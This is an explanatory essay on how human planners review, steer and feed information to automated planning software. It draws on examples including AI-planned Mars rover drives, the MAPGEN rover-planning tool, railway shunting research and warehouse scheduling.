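# Human Planners as Overseers of Automated Planning Software and as Its Source of Feedback

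## What does it mean to oversee planning software and to be its source of feedback?

Planning software is any program that assigns tasks to people, machines, places or times within a set of limits. This includes scheduling software and AI models that do the same job. Much of this software doesn't observe the work it plans or carry out the plan. People do both for it by checking a proposed plan, passing it on to whoever does the work, and reporting what happened. Below, "planner" always means one of these people, not the program.

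Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, planned two routes for Perseverance, the Mars rover that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates for NASA. The rover drove 210 metres along the first on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres along the second on 10 December. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody on Earth can steer one directly. For 28 years human drivers had instead sketched each route in advance as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) recounts. A bad route can end a mission, as it did in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

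For the December drives, the model worked from orbital photographs and terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers had first given it data and experience from years of driving. They then ran its commands on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They reviewed the route and made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the engineers split the route there more precisely than the model had. They also planned the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's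 *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*.

JPL's own release, however, says that the model used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, and that AI planned the route without input from human route planners. That is hard to reconcile with the corridor and the hand-drawn opening stretch. JPL may mean only that the images came from the same archive. Anthropic's account is more believable on this point because the company had little reason to publicize a gap in its model's information.

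The drivers and engineers were doing two different jobs. Oversight means checking a proposed plan and approving, changing or rejecting it. The simulation, the review and the finer split of the corridor were all oversight, done before the rover moved. Feedback means information about the actual state of the work that returns to the software and can change its next plan. The years of driving data were a slow form of feedback, a record of earlier drives that engineers collected and handed over. New information also came back from Mars after the December drives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that NASA could draw the rover's actual path beside the planned one, and that the drivers could replay the trip in a visualisation tool to see why the rover's onboard navigation had picked one path over another. This information went to people, and it becomes feedback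 to the route-planning model only if somebody passes it on. Neither Anthropic nor JPL mentions anyone doing so.

The drivers repaired one plan by splitting the corridor, but the model may well plan the next corridor between ripples in the same way unless someone also gives it the ground-level photographs or an instruction about such corridors. A person can oversee plans carefully and still be a poor source of feedback. A dispatcher might do the opposite, entering every delay into the software within minutes but forwarding every plan unread.

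### Planning, scheduling and replanning

In *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011), a plan specifies which actions to take and in what order, while a schedule gives each action an exact time. For example, a plumbing firm with two plumbers, Ana and Ben, might have a customer with no hot water. The plan could be to shut off the gas, replace a valve and test the boiler, in that order, and the schedule could have Ana start at eight on Tuesday.

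The same paper describes a grey zone between planning and scheduling, and usage also varies by trade. In *A Unified View on Planning, Scheduling and Dispatching in Production Systems* (2014), which covers factories, planning means matching supply to demand with limited resources, and scheduling means carrying out those decisions at a certain time. In *Planning and Scheduling Business Processes under Control-Flow Uncertainty* (2026), the planning step selects activities, and the scheduling step chooses who does them and when they start. Some programs do both at once, which is a good reason to use "planning software" for both.

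A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. In the usual notation, set out in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), a task $t_i$ has a duration $d(t_i)$, a start time $s(t_i)$ and a finish time $f(t_i) = s(t_i) + d(t_i)$. One constraint might forbid the task from starting before some time $\tau_i$, so that $s(t_i) \ge \tau_i$. Another might require one task to finish before the next begins, or limit how many tasks can use a resource at once. Constraints can also concern space. For example, Perseverance's self-driving software may pick routes only inside areas that NASA calls "keep-in zones". The objective is the quantity that the software tries to maximize or minimize within the constraints, such as total cost or the time at which the last task ends.

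Suppose the plumbing firm has four jobs on Tuesday and both plumbers start at eight. The boiler should take two hours and needs a gas licence, which only Ana has. A shower will take three hours, a tap one hour and a drain one hour, but the customer with the drain is out until eleven. The objective is to finish the last job as early as possible. Ignoring travel time, the software might give Ana the boiler, the tap and the drain, and Ben the shower. Everything is then done by noon, and no schedule can finish earlier, because the drain takes an hour and can't be started before eleven. Replanning is computing a new plan when the facts or constraints change, for instance when the boiler turns out to need three hours.

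Real problems have the same parts, but more of them. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, based a planning problem on NASA's lunar rover VIPER. The rover has 24 hours in an area of scientific interest. It must drill at three sites for five and a half hours each, which leaves about seven and a half hours to reach the exit and survey at least 190 metres of ground along the way. Craters block some paths, and the low sun blinds the navigation cameras when the rover travels in some directions. The objective rewards completed drilling and surveying and penalises time. Science teams currently solve and verify such routes by hand, which Ho and colleagues consider impractical when timelines and constraints keep shifting. They built planning software for the task and added an assistant based on a large language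 model, a type of AI that works with text. The assistant reruns the software under conditions the scientists choose and explains the result. It cannot override the software's route and does not tell the scientists what to do, so they still decide on the plan.

### Open and closed loops

Engineers call a control system open-loop if it runs its commands as issued, whatever happens, as a toaster on a timer does. In a closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, a measurement of the result changes the next command.

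The plumbing firm's planning software has no sensor on the customer's boiler, so if the repair overruns, the software will keep treating Ana as free at ten unless someone reports the delay. The table shows the value of such a report.

| | Ana | Ben | Last job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Boiler 8–10, tap 10–11, drain 11–12 | Shower 8–11 | 12:00 |
| Boiler takes three hours, nobody reports it | Boiler 8–11, tap 11–12, drain 12–1 | Shower 8–11 | 1:00 |
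| Boiler takes three hours, Ana phones at ten | Boiler 8–11, tap 11–12 | Shower 8–11, drain 11–12 | 12:00 |

The program is the same in all three rows. The result in the last row is better than in the second because Ana phoned, a dispatcher typed in a new duration, and the software then assigned the drain to Ben. The software gets its feedback through these two people, so that feedback is only as quick and accurate as they are. If Ana had phoned at noon, the new schedule would have saved nothing.

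Figures from Mars missions show the same contrast. For more than two years after landing in 2021, Perseverance carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed beforehand (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The team could not easily predict how long an activity would take on Mars, so it typically overestimated and added margin, according to JPL (2024). Margin is a form of slack, which is spare time, stock, staff or equipment that lets a plan absorb an error or a delay. An open loop needs plenty of slack and wastes much of it. Before Perseverance landed, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) cited evidence that rover activities took 28% less time than predicted, on average. The opposite problem is a plan that breaks. *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2013) repeats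 an estimate that the Mars Pathfinder rover spent between 40% and 75% of its time in 1997 doing nothing because of plan failure. Rovers typically receive new commands only once a day, so they can lose many hours when a plan breaks.

On 5 October 2023 the Perseverance team moved part of its scheduling onto the rover, to a program called the On Board Planner. The program computes a new schedule when, for example, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity ends sufficiently early or late (JPL, 2025). Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, counted 6,917 of these scheduling cycles over 429 Martian days, or about sixteen a day. Over the same period people on Earth prepared 257 plans, fewer than one a day. They still choose the activities and the hours in which each may happen, and the program shifts activities within those limits. Aerospace America's *First autonomous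 mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

The rover can easily reschedule when an activity finishes late, because it can measure the delay, but working out why something went wrong can take people. Shortly before the switch, the rover's steering motors faulted on three days out of four. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team examined images of the ground and saw that in the first two cases the rocks beside the wheels had not moved. Together with the mission's scientists, they concluded that most of the bulk of these rocks was held fast below the surface. The drivers then commanded fewer turns on the spot and shorter drives in that terrain. The rover's sensors supplied the motor data, but the feedback that changed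 the plan came from people who had examined and discussed the images.

Directing a machine that runs its own loop is called supervisory control. In the strict sense, a person programs a computer from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while the computer senses and acts on the process. Thomas B. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening where necessary and learning from experience. Perseverance's drivers fit this description well when they work with AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system. They select the waypoints, and AutoNav maps hazards and steers between them, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). When AutoNav could not find a way through a stretch of difficult ground in 2024, the drivers intervened and for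 two months planned only as far as they could safely see. Verma and colleagues report that these drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 for drives with AutoNav. The plumbing firm's dispatcher may also perform all six of Sheridan's functions, but falls outside the strict definition because the scheduling software relies on the dispatcher to close its loop.

### Two meanings of coupling

People who write about automation and accidents use "coupling" in two senses. The first is the link between software and process, meaning whether the software senses the work and acts on it directly. In a loosely coupled planning system, people bring information to the software or take its plans to the work, usually with time to intervene. The plumbing firm's system is loosely coupled, and so was JPL's when Claude drew its routes. Tightly coupled automation reads sensors and acts on the process directly,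 leaving people little time between its decision and the effect. AutoNav does this, as does much of the automation in cockpits and reactor control rooms.

The second meaning of coupling comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He treats coupling as a property of the process, whether or not a computer is involved. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight and loose coupling. In a tightly coupled process, the work cannot wait, the steps have one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack beyond what the designers built in. In a loosely coupled process, delays are tolerable, the order can change, and substitutes can be found by chance as well as planned in advance. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam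 is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate the failure of one part from the others. Perrow treats complexity, the tendency of parts to interact in unexpected ways, as a separate property, so the dam counts as simple despite its tight coupling.

Later definitions of coupling differ slightly, but all of them describe the process itself, and none mentions how software connects to it. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a process is tightly coupled if, once begun, it must finish within a certain period. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) emphasises how fast a change in one part affects the rest. It describes air traffic control as deliberately loosened, because the distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake. SEBoK's engineering glossary entry, *Loose Coupling (glossary)* (2025),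 requires only that events in different elements can occur independently.

A system can therefore have one of these properties without the other. Perseverance's On Board Planner senses and acts directly, yet much of what it schedules can wait or move. Waldram mentions a film of dust devils that ran two hours early, which delighted a scientist. The reverse combination is more awkward. AHRQ's summary treats hospitals as tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. A program that drew up a hospital's operating list, with no sensors of its own, would depend on staff to report every overrun while the patients' conditions kept changing. The amount of slack in a process also changes over time. A spacecraft that can postpone a photograph cannot postpone its actions during a landing. *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* points out that there may then be too little time to prepare a response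 once something has gone wrong.

From here on, "coupling" on its own means the link between software and process. "Slack" refers to Perrow's property, so a process he would call tightly coupled has little slack.

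## How do planners steer and check a plan?

The plumbing firm's dispatcher reads the schedule, answers the phone and types in a new duration when a job overruns. Factories employ people, usually called schedulers, to do much the same. Researchers have watched some of them at work since the 1960s.

### What fills a planner's day

In a 2004 study, Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy observed and interviewed planners in different industries, and questioned them afterwards about particular decisions. MacCarthy (2006) reports in *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control* that the planners spent little time generating schedules. In most cases an information system produced the schedule, and the planners carried it out by getting materials, machines and people into place and working around whatever was missing.

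The 2004 study separates the tasks planners carry out from the roles they hold. Formal tasks include keeping a plant loaded, and maintenance tasks include checking data from different sources. Compensation tasks make up for faults elsewhere, such as a shortage caused by a late order. The roles are interpersonal (building the contacts through which people trade favours), informational (collecting, interpreting and passing on news) and decisional. To support these tasks and roles, planners monitor stock levels and jobs about to join the schedule, and watch for sudden breakdowns. MacCarthy advises companies to look for the compensation tasks and reduce them by repairing the process or the information system, so he doesn't treat everything planners do as work that a person has to do.

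The study covered seven planners in four companies, according to *Scheduling the scheduling task* (Larco, Fransoo and Wiers, 2017). The study did not measure how the planners divided their time, but Larco and his co-authors measured this for schedulers at a large chemical company, which had put 36 schedulers for its European plants in one building. Four observers followed seven or eight of them (the paper's abstract and method section disagree) through nineteen eight-hour shifts. They recorded when each task started and ended, its purpose, and who or what had prompted it.

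| Role | Examples | Average share of time | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Answering a sales representative, asking a plant about capacity | 50.5% | 23.1–76.9% |
| Decisional | Scheduling and rescheduling | 27.1% | 6.0–53.8% |
| Monitoring | Checking stocks and production orders | 10.6% | 2.2–39.2% |
| Transactional | Issuing delivery notes, updating product data | 4.6% | 0–19.7% |

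The rest was probably breaks and idle time, which the observers also logged. The estimate that monitoring takes up a tenth of the job is rough, because the line between monitoring and informational work is blurred. The published list of codes counts reading e-mail as monitoring, whereas an earlier version, *Scheduling the scheduling task* (Larco, Wiers and Fransoo, 2013), counts it as informational.

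The observers counted negotiation under the other roles, so it has no row of its own, but it appears in the log of a single hour. At 9:35 one planner began comparing possible production sequences, then broke off after seven minutes to ask a plant about its capacity and stocks. At 9:51 the planner asked a sales representative to delay some orders to free capacity at the bulk plant. The planner then dealt with a delivery problem, a question about missing stock and an e-mail, before spending 21 minutes on a plan for filling drums. At 10:33 the planner asked a sales representative to change another order. The observers coded both requests to sales representatives as scheduling or rescheduling, so the decisional share includes time spent asking other people to change the orders that had to be scheduled.

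The study counts exceptions but doesn't time them separately either. Planners rescheduled 7.7 times in an average shift and drew up a new schedule 0.7 times. The standard deviations given for these averages are impossibly large for the reported ranges, so the ratio of eleven to one is only approximate. Even so, these planners clearly repaired schedules far more often than they made new ones.

The two versions of the study also differ on who initiates planners' tasks. In the 2013 version, planners started 61% of their tasks on their own initiative, while in the published version, other people prompted about 62%. In both, planners could choose when to start around 85% of their tasks, since most requests came by e-mail. Larco and colleagues also asked planners how often they did certain things and found no correlation between their answers and what the observers saw, which is a good reason to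 distrust surveys of this work.

None of these categories isolates oversight, but a smaller study, *Human Aspects of Scheduling* (Boasson, 2007), comes closer. Boasson spent about seven hours beside a planner he calls Bob at a liquid chemicals factory near Washington, and questioned him for another four the next day. The factory's software could generate schedules but lacked most of the constraints Bob worked with, so Bob used it as a graphic "clipboard" and built the schedule himself. He would pick a job, check it against the constraints he knew, shift other jobs if needed, and accept the first arrangement that worked.

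Bob talked to himself as he did this, to have a reason ready for every decision. Each week a committee reviewed his schedule. It included the plant, production, quality, maintenance and warehouse managers and the person in charge of raw materials. Bob then printed the approved schedule and carried it to the production floor, because the walk let him hear what was going on. Two days of observing one planner can't show how common any of this is. But planners on a mission to Mars also had to defend their plans to colleagues, and this determined how they used a much more capable program.

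### Ways of steering the software

Planners who let software generate a schedule can influence it in several ways. The simplest is to choose among alternatives. The plumbing firm's software might offer three schedules. The dispatcher only has to pick one, but comparing complete schedules takes time, and the best schedule may not be among the three.

A dispatcher can also set weights, numbers that fix how much each goal counts. Suppose the firm now cares about driving as well as finishing early. One schedule ends 240 minutes after eight o'clock and includes 90 minutes of driving. Another ends after 280 minutes and includes 60. If the software minimizes

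$$\text{finishing time} + w \times \text{driving time},$$

the schedules score $240 + 90w$ and $280 + 60w$, which are equal when $w = 4/3$. With a smaller weight the software picks the early finish, and with a larger one it picks less driving. To set the weight well, the dispatcher has to know whether a minute of driving is worth more or less than 80 seconds of finishing time. Few people could say. Prenzel and Ringwelski, in *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications*, drew on several projects with scheduling experts and concluded that the right weights are rarely obvious in advance. People tend to discover what they want by looking at a finished schedule and disliking something in it.

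A planner can steer more directly by fixing part of the plan. If Ben has promised to start the shower at eight, the dispatcher can pin the job to him and to that time, and the software arranges everything else around it. A pin is one kind of input adjustment, a change the planner makes to the data, forecast or constraints from which the software computes a plan. An override is a change to the software's output, as when JPL's engineers split Perseverance's route more finely.

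Finally, the dispatcher can build the plan piece by piece. She can ask the software to place the boiler first, look at the result, and then add the next job. This is a form of mixed-initiative planning, in which the planner and the software take turns making and revising parts of the plan.

### MAPGEN and the approval meeting

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. The ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, decide what to do next and prepare the commands. Scientists asked for more observations than would fit, so that no capacity would go to waste. A person called the tactical activity planner then used a program, MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator), to turn the requests into a plan that respected the rover's energy supply and safety rules. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina,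 Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program from its developers' perspective.

MAPGEN joined two older pieces of software. JPL's plan editor could simulate a plan and flag rule violations, but it couldn't fix them. A reasoning engine from NASA's Ames Research Center could fix them because it represented every start time and duration as a variable linked to others by constraints. Planners also had a separate editor for the day's scientific constraints, such as a requirement that two measurements fall within ten minutes of each other.

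One command, "plan all", left everything to the software. It worked well by the measure the developers had given it, and its plans contained close to the largest possible number of observations, but planners rarely used it. Every plan had to pass an approval meeting, where the planner presented it and scientists and mission specialists criticised it. The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it, but the automatic plans had no structure that a person could easily follow. In another draft of the paper, Bresina and colleagues write more bluntly that the plans "did not allow" the planner to explain their structure. In early user tests, people under time pressure had already found a complete automatic plan too hard to analyse.

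The second reason was that the plans were often poor by standards nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing, or how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. They were "near-optimal" only for a narrower goal than the one people at the meeting cared about. Bresina and colleagues don't separate the two reasons, but a better explanation would have addressed only the first, because a planner who understood why the software had dropped a favourite observation would still have wanted it back.

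The planners preferred smaller operations. Requests not yet in the plan sat in a list called the hopper. With "plan selected goals", the planner picked a few of these and told the software to fit them into the existing plan without breaking any constraint. With "place selected goals", the planner picked a single activity and a rough time for it, and the software searched for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as possible. If an activity took too much effort to place, given its priority, the software stopped trying so that the planner wasn't left waiting.

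Repeating "plan selected goals" gave a similar result to "plan all", but it let the planner watch the plan grow, adjust it along the way, and have a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which matters when a deadline is close. Bresina and colleagues give no figures for how similar the results were or how often planners used each command. They built the software and watched people use it, so their account is good evidence of why planners avoided a function, but we can't tell from it whether the rover lost any observations as a result.

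### Moving one activity without wrecking the rest

Planners also changed plans by dragging activities along a timeline, and MAPGEN kept the plan valid as they did so.

Activity A takes 20 minutes and activity B takes 15. B must start at least 30 minutes after A starts, and both must fit between 09:00 and 11:00. Let $a$ and $b$ be their start times in minutes after 09:00. The constraints that matter are

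$$a \ge 0, \qquad b + 15 \le 120, \qquad b \ge a + 30.$$

B has to end by 11:00, so $b \le 105$. A has to start at least 30 minutes before B, so $a \le 75$. In the other direction, A can't start before 09:00, so $b \ge 30$. A can therefore start between 09:00 and 10:15, and B between 09:30 and 10:45. (A must also end by 11:00, but that would only limit it to 10:40, and B has already limited it further.)

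The software does the same thing for a whole plan, passing each limit along the constraints until no range gets any narrower. Each time that remains in a range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but two such times may not be valid together. For example, A can be at 10:15 and B can be at 09:30, but not in the same schedule. So when the planner fixes the time of one activity, the software has to recalculate the other ranges.

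Suppose a plan has A at 09:00 and B at 09:30, and the planner drags A to 09:50. B's range of permitted start times shrinks to 10:20–10:45, so the software moves B to 10:20, the permitted time closest to where it was. If B had been at 10:30, it would not have moved. If the planner tries to drag A past 10:15, A stops there, because B would no longer fit. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

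Whenever MAPGEN changed a plan, it followed the same rule of disturbing the plan as little as possible. It kept a reference schedule, which recorded where everything currently stood, and looked for a valid plan close to it. The reference schedule included the planner's own changes, so the software left these alone unless they broke a constraint or the planner revised them. The reference schedule didn't have to be valid, so a planner could sketch a rough arrangement in the hopper and have the software turn it into a valid plan.

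Keeping everything in place can also hinder the planner. Suppose A is a drive and C is a ten-minute movement of the rover's arm, which must not happen during a drive. C can come before or after A, so the software has to pick an order. If it puts C after A, a constrained move treats that arbitrary choice like any other constraint, so dragging A to a later time pushes C later too. MAPGEN therefore had another command, the "super-move", which set such arbitrary choices aside until the planner had finished.

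| | A (drive) | C (arm) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 09:00–09:20 | 09:20–09:30 | 09:30–09:45 |
| Constrained move of A to 09:50 | 09:50–10:10 | 10:10–10:20 | 10:20–10:35 |
| Super-move of A to 09:50 | 09:50–10:10 | 09:20–09:30 | 10:20–10:35 |

The super-move leaves C where it was, because the arm can move either before or after the drive. Bresina and colleagues explain that the software removed the activity from the plan and planned it again near the chosen time, though to the planner it felt like dragging. If the replanning failed, the software left the plan unchanged.

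### What MAPGEN's planners still could not do

The developers thought the clearest lesson was that the software needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not do something. A planner whose activity stopped at 10:15 would want to know why. In the example the explanation is short. With A at 10:20, B could not start before 10:50 and would end at 11:05, five minutes too late. A set of constraints like this, which cannot all hold at once, is called a nogood. MAPGEN could display nogoods, and planners found them useful while editing the day's constraints. During planning, though, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, many of them from arbitrary ordering choices that the planner had never seen, and only the developers used them, for debugging. The developers later found ways to shorten a typical nogood by a factor of ten, which still leaves dozens of constraints for a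 planner in a hurry to read.

Planners also had no good way to express a preference. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least thirty minutes and at most six hours apart, but they could not ask for them to be as far apart as possible. They had to approximate this by repeatedly tightening the limits and checking the result, which took too long. Some wanted to freeze a section of the plan so that the software couldn't change it, or to work with a plan that broke a rule and fix it later. The developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on but never got the chance to build it.

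Other planners wanted to ask questions, such as what would have to be removed to make room for another image, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. People are likely to raise these questions at an approval meeting, and a planner who can only try one change after another will answer them slowly.

### Algorithms for the steps that planners recognise

MAPGEN's planners broke a large planning problem into small requests so that they could follow each one. A research project at Netherlands Railways (NS) started from that idea and designed its algorithms around the steps planners already took.

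About 150 of the railway's 400 planners worked on shunting, which means moving trains around a station between services. Trains arrive in the evening, stay overnight on a limited number of tracks, and leave in the morning, often from a different track and with their carriages in a different combination. The planners worked out on paper where each train would stand, when it would go through the washing track, which route it would take across the station and who would drive it. They entered the plan into a computer only when they had finished.

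The researchers analysed in depth how one planner at Zwolle station worked, and checked the result in less detail with two others. One task was to clear several tracks for a night of maintenance. For each train on those tracks, the planner looked for a free track elsewhere. If there was none, the planner could relax a requirement, for example by skipping the wash, or take another train's track and find a new place for that train. Moving that train might displace a third, and so on. Such a chain is hard to retrace on paper, so planners did not follow it far and accepted a broken requirement instead.

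Although a single program could have solved the whole problem, the researchers split it into four subtasks: finding a track, matching arriving carriages to departing trains, finding a route, and assigning drivers. They built algorithms for the first three into a prototype and were still working on the fourth. A planner could run the algorithms one after another as a fully automatic procedure, or do most of the work by hand and use the software only to find a route. The planner and the software could also share the work. For example, the software could offer the five best tracks for a train, let the planner choose one, and then work out the route automatically.

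This design should make a plan easier to follow, because each step deals with a question the planner already had. It may also give a worse plan, because an algorithm that treats the whole station at once can find combinations that separate steps will miss. The researchers accepted this risk and expected planners to use the simpler algorithms more. They had no evidence for that yet, but planned to have a large number of working planners compare a version with only manual editing, one with small algorithms and one with a single automatic button.

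### Testing the features on people

Prenzel and Ringwelski ran a comparison of this kind, though with 35 students who had no experience of scheduling. They gave the students six tasks, each with four vehicles and about 25 jobs. One task was to add an urgent job as early as possible without changing anything before ten o'clock. Another was to have a particular vehicle finish by noon and move its remaining jobs to the other vehicles. The students had up to fifteen minutes per task and aimed to keep travel time low and the workload balanced.

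The interface had eight features. Two coloured the timeline to show where a job could go. The other six let the participant optimize one job, one vehicle, a chosen group of jobs or the whole schedule, fit a job into a sequence, or pin it in place. Prenzel and Ringwelski combined the features into five versions of the interface and added a sixth version without any of them.

Colouring alone was not enough, because without automatic optimization many participants reached a point where the remaining jobs no longer fitted. They tended to give up rather than undo earlier decisions. The two versions that did best overall both had pins. One could optimize the whole schedule, and the other could optimize single jobs, vehicles and groups. Neither was significantly better than the other on any task. Removing the pins from the whole-schedule version made the schedules worse, even though participants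 could still rearrange the result by hand. Prenzel and Ringwelski conclude that planners should enter their wishes before the software optimizes, because repairing a schedule afterwards tends to spoil it.

That finding is more reliable than the contrast between manual and automatic work. Participants did each task manually before repeating it with the automatic features, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The comparison between versions with and without pins doesn't have this problem, because both were tested in the second round. But the groups were small, with seven people using the version without pins and fourteen using each of the best two. The lack of a significant difference between the best two is therefore weak evidence that building a plan in pieces has no disadvantage.

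People also used "undo" far more often with the two best versions. They would optimize, look at the result, reverse it and try something else. This fits what experts had told Prenzel and Ringwelski about weights, that people recognise what they want when they see it. An interface for planners therefore needs to let them try things quickly and reverse them. Planners could not work this way with a command that took ten minutes to run or could not be reversed, however good its plans were.

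The experiment leaves out most of what made MAPGEN's planners cautious. Prenzel and Ringwelski wrote the preferences into the tasks because the students lacked the expertise to form their own. No student had to explain a schedule to a committee or deal with its consequences the next day. A student could reasonably accept whatever the software produced if the travel time was low and the pinned jobs stayed in place. Working planners, whom the study didn't include, might use the same buttons quite differently.

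Research of this kind is scarce. Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Marrying math and mind*, searched for work on production planning published since 2000 and found 34,397 papers on designing planning systems. Only 856 dealt with the human role, and 24 remained after the reviewers removed irrelevant papers and followed up citations. They had to take much of their design advice from research on forecasting and information systems. They conclude that ease of use largely decides whether people accept a system at first, while its perceived usefulness determines how they treat its proposals later. MAPGEN's "plan all" fits that pattern quite well. It was very easy to use, but planners didn't use it because its plans were of little help to them in the meeting.

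### Steering in ordinary language

Planners can also make requests of planning software through a large language model, as with the assistant that Ho and colleagues built for lunar rover routes. MAPGEN's planners wanted something similar in 2004, when they asked what they would have to drop to make room for another image. With such an assistant, a planner at an approval meeting could put a colleague's objection to the software and get an answer before the meeting ended.

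The assistant has to turn a request in ordinary language into an exact constraint or objective before the planning software can use it. "Keep the images well apart" could mean at least an hour apart or as far apart as possible, and the two may give different plans. A planner who types the request instead of setting a limit by hand has to check how the assistant interpreted it as well as the resulting plan, so the assistant should show the constraint it added. Otherwise, the planner may defend a plan that doesn't match what they asked for.

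The field studies of factory planners described above all predate these assistants. In the chemical company's control room, finding and passing on information took up half of the working day, and at least two planners had to tell sales staff the status of orders because the company's main software updated late. A language model connected to up-to-date records could probably take over some of those replies. It would help less when a planner asks to delay an order, because the other person has to agree.

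## What do planners know that the software cannot sense?

A language model can give a sales representative an order's status only if a person or a device has recorded it. Planners also rely on facts that were never recorded or that contradict the records. Private information means relevant facts that the planner has and the software does not. JPL's engineers had private information about the ripples beside Perseverance's route because they had photographs that the model had not received. Such information is rarely secret. Everybody on a factory floor may know that a machine is down, but this is still private information if the software has no record of it.

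### Missing facts and how they reach the software

Perevalova, Oette and Findeisen (2025), in *AI-Assisted Integrative Workforce and Capacity Management*, describe a factory whose assembly workers pick their own orders from a planning board. The company's main planning system holds the orders, due dates and lists of materials. It doesn't model whether a machine has a defect, a workstation is temporarily closed, a worker's safety briefing has expired, or a worker cannot tolerate the adhesive an order requires. Perevalova and her co-authors consider late and scattered shop-floor information the biggest obstacle to flexible rescheduling.

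Planners need to report some of these facts more often than others. A machine defect can appear or disappear within the hour, so they need to report each change. An intolerance to adhesive may last for years, so one entry is enough. The table sorts missing facts into four groups, with examples from the plumbing firm.

| Missing fact | Example | Usual route to the software | How it gets lost or arrives late |
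|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of people and equipment | Ben's van has broken down | The dispatcher marks Ben as unavailable | Ben phones the customer but not the office |
| Wrong record | The stock list shows two valves, but the shelf is empty | Corrected record | Nobody looks at the shelf until Ana needs a valve |
| Coming event | A hard frost will burst pipes at the weekend | Input adjustment to the expected number of jobs | The dispatcher hears the forecast after the weekend rota has gone out |
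| Unwritten constraint or preference | A customer does not want Ben back | New constraint, or an override if the program has no field for it | The one dispatcher who remembers is on holiday |

Corrected records and new constraints affect every later plan, so they are usually worth entering. But they can stay in the software after the reasons for them have gone. If the customer forgives Ben, the software will keep sending Ana until someone deletes the constraint. A report after the fact comes too late for the plan it concerns but can improve the next one. If Ana notes that a boiler took three hours because it sits behind a fitted cupboard, the dispatcher can allow three hours next year.

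An override fixes one plan but usually leaves no record of the reason. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* examines warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software prescribes which items to pack in which box and in what order. Workers deviated from the instructions on 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, but overall the deviations increased packing time. If a log shows only which box the worker used, a reader cannot tell which changes were well informed.

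Even a stated reason can be hard to assess. In July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing software that recommends where warehouse employees should work, and that some managers were bypassing it. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes one manager asking whether the system understood that a tall, 250-pound man "is way better at chasing" than a 67-year-old woman under five feet. The manager may have watched both of them work, or may be guessing from age and build. The software has neither kind of information, and Amazon cannot tell from an override whether the manager acted on knowledge or prejudice.

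Input adjustments have a different weakness, which is that planners can give their own information too little weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 drums, and a planner who has just heard about an extra order for 60 expects 160. With equal weights, the planner enters 130, which leaves out half of the extra order. The following week the software forecasts 100 again, and the planner, who has no news but a hunch that sales will be 90, enters 95. It would have been better to enter 160 in the first week and 100 in the second.

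One remedy is to ask the planner only how many drums to add because of the new order, and leave the rest of the forecast to the software. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a whole forecast, as long as people make random errors when they process the data that the algorithm already uses. Perfectly consistent forecasters would do equally well either way. Experiments with students and paid online workers supported this result, although none of them had a planner's experience with the product.

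People can also enter false information on purpose. Some Amazon warehouses hid working hours by editing time records, according to an internal company document described in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Amazon replied that the document recorded isolated observations from an early pilot and that the problems were neither widespread nor lasting. If a manager edits the hours, the software loses the correct count and bases the next staffing plan on a false one.

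### Better computation or new information

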